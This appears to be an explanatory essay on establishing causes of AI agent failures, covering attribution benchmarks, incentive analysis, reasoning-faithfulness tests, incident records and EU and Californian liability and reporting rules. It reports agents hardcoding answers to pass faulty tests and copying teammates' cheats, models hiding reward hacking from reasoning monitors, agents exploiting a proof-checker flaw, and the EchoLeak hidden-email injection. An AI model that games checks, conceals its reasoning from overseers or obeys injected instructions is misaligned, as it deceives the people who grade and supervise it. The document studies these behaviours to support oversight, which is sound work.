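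Of the steps that at least one specialist flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. So when one specialist flagged a step, any given second specialist had also flagged it only about 48% of the time. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. One specialist may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

The specialists were asked to mark every incorrect action, including those the agents later corrected. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a mistake, and the figures don't measure how often experts would disagree about the decisive step alone. But the figures are consistent with the review in which Ma and colleagues doubted 14 of 29 human labels.

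MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many specialists flagged them and scores a model on how well its ranking matches. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 out of 1 on long transcripts and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guessing. Asking three different models once each usually worked a little better than asking one model three times.

In and colleagues conclude that language models did badly on Who&When because the benchmark allowed only one answer. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't score the same transcripts both ways, and a ranking score gives partial credit. Newer models do better on Who&When, which also suggests that the earlier models' ability was part of the problem. The ranking is still more useful to a developer than a single label, because it separates the steps that every expert would fix from those that are a matter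 of taste.

### Sets of repairs instead of a culprit

A developer who wants to prevent the next failure may not need to know each cause's share of responsibility. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) look for the minimal repair family, which contains every set of corrections that makes the run succeed and has no smaller subset that would also work.

For the outage, the family contains one set of two corrections, keeping the file and keeping the password. For the data loss, it contains two sets of one correction each, keeping the backup in one and keeping the database in the other. This shows a developer that the outage needs both corrections and the data loss needs only one. Shapley values don't show this difference because the two errors have equal shares in both incidents.

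The search uses a graph of which messages influenced which:

1. Keep only the messages that could have influenced the failure.
2. Replace each one with a correct version and replay the rest of the run.
3. Test pairs of messages that didn't work alone. The two must come from different agents, neither may have influenced the other, and both must feed into some later step.

The method found the exact family in all 90 simulated workflows, using an average of 25 replays instead of the 56 needed to try every message and every pair of messages. It also succeeded in all 24 tests with a small language model, using 10 model calls instead of 21. Replaying one message at a time missed every case that needed two repairs. Picking the two messages with the highest Shapley values found those cases, but also recommended two repairs where either one was enough.

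These tests were easier than a real investigation, because the researchers had planted the errors and supplied the correct messages. The method also needed a complete graph. When the researchers hid 10% of the arrows, the share of exact answers fell from 100% to 55%. The method found nothing in 30 cases where two errors in sequence both needed repair, because it doesn't test such pairs. Within one agent's run, each step normally influences the next, so almost any two errors would be in sequence.

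Testing every pair of steps without a graph takes a lot of computation. A 50-step run has 50 single steps and 1,225 pairs, so testing each with 32 continuations would take about 41,000 continuations. An investigator would have to narrow the list first, and a judge looking for a single cause may discard one of two steps that together caused the failure.

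## Judging an agent from outside

Failure attribution starts after something has gone wrong, but people who oversee an agent also want to know beforehand what it is likely to do and whether they can believe its stated reasons. They often have to judge this from outside, because many agents run on models whose developers keep the internal workings private. They can still analyse the incentives in the agent's design, calculate how far its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, test its written reasoning, and run experiments on the agent.

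### Incentives in the agent's design

Causal influence diagrams, which Hahm and colleagues had agents draw for themselves, can also help agent designers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them in *Agent Incentives* to find which variables an agent could influence to raise its utility, the quantity it is trained to maximise.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility when the user clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

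- from the posts to clicks
- from the posts to the user's later opinions, and from those to clicks
- from the user's original opinions to the later ones
- from the original opinions to the system's model of the user, and from that model to the choice of posts

Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental control incentive when influencing a variable is a means of gaining utility. The test keeps the agent's best decision fixed and changes the variable alone, to the value that some other decision would have given it. If this would change the expected utility, the agent has the incentive.

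Suppose a calm post gets a click 40% of the time and leaves the user's opinions alone. An inflammatory post makes the user angry, and angry users click on it 50% of the time. Users who stayed calm would click on it only 30% of the time. The inflammatory post is the best choice for clicks, and 20 percentage points of its 50% click rate come from changing the user's opinions, so the recommender has an incentive to change them.

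Designers rarely have such numbers, but they can often check for the incentive without them. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because the recommender can't change the past. The absence of a path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, while a path shows only that the incentive exists for some numbers, not how strong it is.

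Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the example, the inflammatory post would then score 0.3 and the calm one 0.4, so the recommender would show the calm one. This removes the recommender's incentive to change opinions but doesn't guarantee that they stay the same. If inflammatory posts also appealed to calm users, the recommender would show them and anger people as a side effect.

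This conclusion depends on the diagram being right. Suppose engineers retrain the click predictor every night on the user's latest clicks. Today's posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks in the training data, which affect tomorrow's predictions. Retraining thus recreates the path through the user's opinions, which the designers' diagram leaves out. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

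They also point out that designers often know the arrows because they built the system. This is less true of agents with general-purpose tools. If the maintenance agent's score depends on the number of alerts, and nobody noticed that its account can edit the alert thresholds, the diagram will lack the most important arrow, the one from the agent's actions to the thresholds.

A related test, which shows which variables an optimal agent could respond to, first deletes every arrow into the decision from an observation that gives no useful information about the utility. The diagram then allows an incentive to respond to a variable exactly when a path leads from that variable to the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, gender has no effect on grades, so its arrow is deleted. Race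 affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects grades, so the path from race to the prediction remains. Withholding the school's name removes that path. Overseers would want such a path from a shutdown button, since they want the agent to respond when somebody presses it.

These tests assume that the agent chooses optimally, and cover only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the diagrams to repeated decisions by agents with limited memory and attention. Researchers have used the older diagrams to model reward tampering, deception and manipulation, but the paper's worked examples concern household saving and investment.

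### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

An overseer who has only watched an agent may have no causal diagram to analyse. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much such an observer can predict. The paper assumes the agent has a causal model of its environment and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. It also assumes the agent is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it. Both assumptions make the observer's task easier.

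In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients belong to five equally common groups, which the observer can't see. The agent will soon treat patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. The table shows which treatments lead to recovery under two models the agent might have, first as observed and then with the blood pressure drug.

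| Group | Blood pressure as observed | Recovers, as observed | Recovers with second drug, model 1 | Recovers with second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled | With B | With B | With B |
| 2 | Uncontrolled | With B | With neither | With A |
| 3 | Uncontrolled | With A | With B | With A |
| 4 | Controlled | With either | With either | With either |
| 5 | Uncontrolled | With neither | With B | With A |
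| *Recovery rate with A* | | *40%* | *20%* | *80%* |
| *Recovery rate with B* | | *60%* | *80%* | *40%* |

Both models match everything the observer has seen. They agree about groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already under control, and differ about the other three, which nobody has observed with controlled blood pressure. For patients on the second drug, the agent will choose B if it has model 1 and A if it has model 2. Watching the agent in the original environment cannot show which model it has.

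An observer can sometimes rule out a decision. If the agent knows nothing else about the patient, it is certain not to choose A exactly when

P(controlled and recovers | B) − [P(controlled and recovers | A) + P(uncontrolled | A)] > 0

The first term is the worst case for B, in which every patient with uncontrolled blood pressure would fail to recover once the second drug controlled it. The bracketed term is the best case for A, in which all such patients would recover. In the example, the left side is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. Swapping A and B gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out B either. The same worst-case reasoning produced the wide ranges for restarts when load was missing from the logs.

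Suppose instead that 90% of the observed patients already had controlled blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients had controlled blood pressure and recovered with B, compared with 30% with A. The left side would be 0.8 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4, and the observer could be sure that the agent won't choose A. Overseers can therefore learn a lot from behaviour about conditions that were common during testing, but little about the rare conditions that worry them most.

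Watching the agent in several environments, or knowing part of the causal graph, narrows the possibilities for what it will do. Richens and Everitt prove that the whole causal model can be recovered from a robust agent's decisions, but only if those decisions are good across an enormous range of shifts. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that blood pressure will change but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision.

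Relaxing the assumptions lowers both figures. If the agent's model is slightly wrong about the observed environment, they fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover, they fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing links the agent's goal to the one the observer measures, both fall to −1, and the observer can't predict from behaviour what the agent will do, even though agents with hidden goals are the ones an overseer most needs to predict.

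#### Harm and fairness

Bellot and colleagues conclude that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an agent believes its decisions to be. Their theorems support this fully for fairness but only partly for harm.

One measure of fairness compares the outcome for people in one group with the outcome the agent believes the same people would have had in another group. Suppose 70% of the people in a group do well. The difference could be anything from −70 to +30 percentage points, whatever else the agent does. The range always includes zero, so an observer can never prove that the agent believes its decisions are unfair. It is also always 100 points wide, so an observer can never show that the agent believes they are close to fair. An auditor can still measure whether one group does worse than another, but can't determine what the agent believes about the counterfactual.

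A decision harms someone, on their definition, if that person would have done better under a default decision. Here the observed outcomes do set limits. In the original environment, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B. If B is the default, choosing A must harm at least 20% of patients and can harm at most 60%. If A is the default, choosing B harms between 0% and 40%. These limits follow from the arithmetic that bounds the probability of necessity. (The formula printed in the theorem gives different limits, and must contain a mistake, because it implies that a decision can be harmful compared with itself.)

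### The agent's written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act. If this reasoning were accurate and complete, it would answer many questions that behaviour leaves unanswered. Investigators can test the reasoning causally by treating each written step as a variable and intervening on it.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for single sentences, much as Shah resamples the steps of an agent's run:

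1. Restore the reasoning to the point just before the sentence, and have the model continue 100 times to a final answer.
2. Do the same from just after the sentence.
3. From the continuations in step 1, keep those that began with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Measure how much the final answers differ between the two sets.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both sets have the same mix of answers. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one appears in 90% of continuations with the sentence. If the right answer appears in 40% of continuations without the sentence, the divergence is about 0.75. If it appears in 85%, the divergence is about 0.01, so the sentence had little effect on the answer.

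Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems by a model with 14 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older test, by contrast, interrupts the model after each sentence and has it answer at once, which makes the calculations look most important. A plan doesn't change what the model would answer immediately, but it determines which calculations come next.

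In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading towards 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. Whether the model thinks to check the leading digit matters more than the subtraction that follows.

The evidence comes from a small set of solutions. The method also needs a lot of computation, because testing every sentence in an average solution of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 continuations. Results from two other methods, both based on the model's attention to earlier sentences, correlated only weakly with the resampling results (about 0.2).

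#### Replacing a step

Resampling only tests sentences the model might have written anyway. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step of an agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it, then re-runs the agent from there. Suppose the support agent writes that an order is 10 days old and therefore qualifies for a refund. An investigator changes this to 45 days, which is over the limit. If the agent issues the refund anyway, the stated reason apparently didn't decide the action.

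There is another possible explanation. The agent may have looked at the order record again and corrected the false statement, which is what a careful agent should do. Investigators therefore need more than the bare fact that the action stayed the same. Several methods from 2026 add further checks:

- *RFEval* (2026) calls reasoning faithful only if the change affects the later reasoning or the answer, and if the argument runs consistently from the reasoning to the answer both with and without the change.
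- *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each change so that it should lead to one particular answer, then checks whether the model gives that answer. A drop in accuracy would be weaker evidence, because any confusing text can cause one.
- *Why2Speak* (2026) compares complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and with neutral filler, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having some text there.

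*Why2Speak* also builds the test into training. A correct decision earns 1.3 points instead of 1 if the model would have decided differently after a truncated version of its reasoning. This makes the reasoning matter more, though a model might also earn the bonus by putting off an easy decision until the end.

All these tests examine reasons the model wrote down, but a model can leave out a reason that influenced it. Investigators have to change the model's input to find omitted reasons. In experiments cited by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that relied on a hint in the question acknowledged it in their reasoning less than 20% of the time.

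An overseer can also trace an action back through the agent's record without relying on the agent's own explanation. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), the auditor asks a specific question about the action. When an agent cancels a flight booking, "Which policy allowed this?" and "Where did the booking number come from?" have different answers. The method compares the action with an alternative that lacks the part in question, and uses small open models to find the earlier steps to which the choice between the two is most sensitive. It named the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best of the leading models that read the whole record. Liu and colleagues say the result shows the basis for the action in the visible record, which may differ from what caused the model to act.

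#### Training on what a model writes

Written reasoning can also become less informative during training. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In October 2026, Google reported how a model's reasoning about such hacks changed when training acted directly on that reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted mentions would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to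 the signs in the solutions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from a single comparison of existing runs rather than a planned experiment. According to a report passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's safety documents, Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

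Penalising only a model's final actions during training may not be enough to stop it from learning to conceal reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models trained this way still learned to conceal it, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. However, thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but then does worse on hard tasks. Monitoring may therefore be more dependable when the model needs to write down its reasoning to solve the task.

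### Experiments on groups of agents

Agents often work in teams and read one another's output, so an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that checked for that test's input and returned the wrong answer.

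Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Among the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison between 94% and 4% is also not controlled, because the teammates' behaviour determined which agents saw a cheat. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them are more likely both to see a cheat and to write one. The assigned problem is then a confounder, as load was for restarts. Vaid addressed this by planting records, so that agents with the same problems differed only in what the record contained. The table shows how many cheated.

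| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is large in all three models. Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view is probably due to the team's instructions, which told agents that a submission only had to pass the visible tests to be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that statement, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without it.

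Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the setting.

#### Why the agents copied

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that the team tolerates cheating or by showing code that passes. Vaid separated the two effects by keeping the code the same and changing only the label. Luna copied the cheat 96% of the time when the record called it accepted, and 68% of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated. The label clearly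 matters, but the code itself probably does too, since many agents copied a cheat that nobody had approved.

The agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. Vaid gives more weight to the label experiments, because written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, while changing the label tests the stated reason directly.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid suggests a system should label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

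Seeing an accepted cheat still influenced agents when they moved to a new problem in the same conversation. When the new problem had an empty record, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect had disappeared.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%, but neighbours' behaviour was again not assigned at random, so the difference may not be causal. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

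Every experiment used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that seeing a cheat can cause cheating, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

An uncontrolled case suggests that agents do exploit flaws in the programs that check their work. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They solved 37 in the first hour. One agent then found a flaw in the proof checker, news of it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the checker had accepted bogus solutions to the remaining problems. Of the agents, 9% exploited the flaw deliberately, 5% held back at first but used it after seeing others get ahead, 24% refused to use it, and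 62% never noticed it.

The 5% may have given in to the others' example, but the easier problems were probably gone by then, and agents stuck on harder ones might have used the flaw anyway. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to give some agents the same problems and knowledge of the flaw while hiding the others' progress.

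## Establishing cause after an incident

After an accident, an investigator has only the records that somebody kept, whereas a researcher who wants to know why agents copy one another's cheating can run another experiment. The investigator's conclusion may determine who has to pay. A regulator or court must also establish that the agent harmed somebody, which is partly a causal question.

### What counts as harm

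Like Bellot and colleagues' measure of harm, the most widely accepted definition compares how a person fared with how she would have fared otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula in which the alternative is a default action, such as giving a placebo:

harm = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, and P(y*) is the probability, given everything known about the case, that the default action would have led to outcome y*. U is the value of an outcome to the person. Default outcomes worse than y add nothing to the harm and count separately as benefit.

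In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own, so treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

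Survival rates alone cannot show this difference. If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 20%. The same arithmetic limits what experiments can establish about a single outage. A court considering one death after treatment 2 could put the chance that the patient would have lived without it at 50%, but only if the court knew how the treatment works.

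#### Disputes over the baseline

The answer also depends on the default action. Suppose the maintenance agent leaves a service alone at high load and an outage follows. The agent did no harm if the default is to do nothing, but if the default is to restart, the probability that its inaction caused the outage is between 1/3 and 1. Richens and colleagues choose the default to suit the question, such as a placebo when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging negligence.

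Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a default action can excuse too much. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm, although the drug clearly harmed the patient. They therefore use a default utility, a level of well-being against which to compare the outcome. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

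1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default utility.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" is used here in the sense of Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which matters when the victim would have suffered anyway. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Under the but-for test, the bombing left the refugees no worse off, because they would have died anyway. Under Halpern's definition, the investigator can hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them, and the bombing then counts as harm.

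The default utility also distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than the default in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries where they don't.

A disagreement about which options were available can matter as much as one about the default. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. Bob is hurt, but less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the causal model contains only the options of steering into the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob argues that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. Adding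 that option to the model makes the harm strict. An investigator who models only the options the manufacturer gave the car therefore accepts the manufacturer's defence.

Richens and colleagues also offer a version of their formula that follows particular causal paths, which handles cases like the drone's. Beckers and colleagues reply that the modeller can then choose the paths to get a desired result. Their own definition gives the modeller similar freedom in choosing the default utility, which they consider an advantage because people disagree about what they are entitled to expect. They treat the amount of harm separately in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). A court has to take the default from outside the causal model, for instance from a contract or a professional standard.

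### Records for a later causal test

Whichever definition of cause a court adopts, someone has to work out what would have happened without the suspected cause, and how well they can do that depends on which records the operator saved. The table lists the records needed to replay the incident.

| Record | What an investigator can then test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model's exact input at every step, including text that the harness added | Whether removing or rewording a message changes the outcome | Users' private data |
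| Every tool call and its result | Whether a different result would have changed the agent's decision | Other people's data and trade secrets |
| The versions and settings of the model, harness and tools | How often the same agent repeats the failure | Providers retire old models |
| The random seed and the position in the random sequence | What would have happened in this run with the same luck | Hosted models may answer identical requests differently |
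| A copy of the files, databases and memory that the agent could change | Whether a different action would have led to a different result | Size, and outside services that nobody can copy |

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a broader list of three kinds of cause, modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. System factors, such as the training data or the harness code, come from development. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

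Under one proposal, an incident report would contain a redacted log, the exact model version, settings such as the temperature and seed, and a description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs, the model's written reasoning, a history of changes to the system and the state of each tool before and after use, and give them to investigators on request. For a severe incident, investigators might also get access to the model.

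This list is better suited to reading a run than to replaying it exactly, because it leaves out the position in the random sequence and covers only part of the environment. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that developers can record a trajectory for any agent, including one built on a closed model, but that current testing software gives them little help in replaying the random parts. A developer may then be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect or from chance.

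#### What privacy and cost allow

Text takes little space to store. Huo and colleagues note that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens. That is roughly 400 kilobytes, so a million such runs would fill about 400 gigabytes. Copying a large database at every step would take far more space.

Privacy is the harder limit for logs. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for nothing to be kept. Replacing names with codes protects privacy only partly, because attackers can sometimes still identify the people (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

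Keeping logs only briefly is a problem when harm is discovered late. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the developer recognising the risk in advance.

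### Causation in court

In ordinary liability cases, a court usually starts with the but-for test: would the harm have happened without the defendant's fault or the product's defect? In common-law countries, a civil claimant generally has to show that the fault or defect more likely than not caused the harm.

Replaying an incident can sometimes show that a defect more likely than not caused it. Suppose an agent with a defect deletes a customer's files in 30% of replays, and a corrected version does so in 10%. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the probability that the defect caused the original deletion is at least 67%. The lower bound exceeds 50% whenever the defect more than doubles the rate of deletion. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the probability could be between 33% and 100%, so the replays would be inconclusive. Both calculations assume that the replays reproduce the conditions of the incident.

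#### The EU's product liability rules

An injured customer can rarely run such replays, because the developer holds the logs and the model. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, shifts some of this burden to the defendant. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court has to presume some of these in certain situations:

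- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

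The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a home-storage agent ignores "keep" labels, and a family's photographs disappear. Deleted files are a typical result of that defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused the loss. The developer could rebut this with a log showing that a family member deleted the folder, or with replays in which a corrected agent deletes the photographs just as often. Under these rules, a good causal record mainly helps a defendant who did not cause the damage.

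Before the directive, the EU's Court of Justice had already allowed national courts to presume causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence without a scientific consensus. It did so in *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* recounts.

The directive also makes it less important to divide responsibility precisely. Several companies can each be liable for the whole of the same damage, and an outsider's contribution, such as an attacker's hidden instruction, does not reduce a company's liability to the victim. Degrees of responsibility or Shapley values might help only afterwards, when the companies share the compensation among themselves under national law.

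The directive has considerable gaps. Only people can claim, not companies, and data used for professional purposes don't count, so the online shop that lost its customer database could not use it. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable company, but a developer may keep its logs for only 30 days. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant still has, so a developer that has deleted its logs may escape the presumption that follows from withholding them. The claimant could still try the rule for excessively difficult cases.

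A business that only uses an agent is generally outside the directive unless it substantially modifies the agent and then puts it into service. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped here. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosure and proof for claims that someone's fault led to damage by an AI system. The European Commission has withdrawn the proposal, so such claims depend on each country's own law.

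### Duties to report an incident

A regulator needs to hear about an incident well before a court could decide its cause. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Reasonable likelihood is a low standard, which a provider can usually meet without replaying the incident.

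The duty will have little practical effect for some time. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions, but it will cover hardly any systems until the high-risk rules apply. (Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counted incident reporting among the delayed rules before the amendment became law.) Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities.

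The amendment also requires reports to go to the Commission's AI Office, instead of national authorities, for most high-risk systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to keep all the data needed to check compliance, but the order cannot recover data the company has already deleted.

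Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty is separate, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to leave the cause vague.

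The forms differ in how much information they request about causes. Sidhu and colleagues report that the Commission's template for general-purpose models initially requests a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework requests a judgement from the start on whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories for human error, misuse and overreliance. Categorising causes early makes incidents easier to compare, but it encourages people to guess at causes before anyone has tested them.

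California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition, but the EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't include near misses. A California developer may therefore have to report an incident with no causal link to an injury, but must judge whether the model's behaviour was deceptive, which is hard to establish from outside.

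### What developers' accounts establish

EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much of a cause can remain unknown after a repair. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make the agent reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The researchers had produced the leak themselves, which is stronger evidence than reading the logs and establishes that the email was enough to trigger the leak.

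It does not establish why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues point out that the model may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from the user's request, or may have recognised the difference and obeyed anyway. The harness also failed to filter the email and the reply, for reasons that are not public. These faults need different remedies. The public advisories omitted the logs, the model's reasoning and the details of the repair, so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft had removed the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

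A 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and the cause could not be found in any transcript. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback from users, memory and newer data. It suggested, as an appropriately cautious hypothesis, that changes which looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in the flattery when combined. Going back to the old version would test whether the update as a whole was responsible, but finding which combination of the three changes was responsible could require comparing eight versions of the model, one for each possible combination.

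### Accountability and the single faulty step

Supporters of detailed causal explanations argue that they show who could have prevented the harm. When a hidden instruction on a web page misleads an agent, for example, the developer could have filtered the input, and the business using the agent could have blocked untrusted sites. Ezell and colleagues also warn that outsiders can't hold a company accountable if it keeps the analysis internal, and that developers have little incentive to publish some of their findings.

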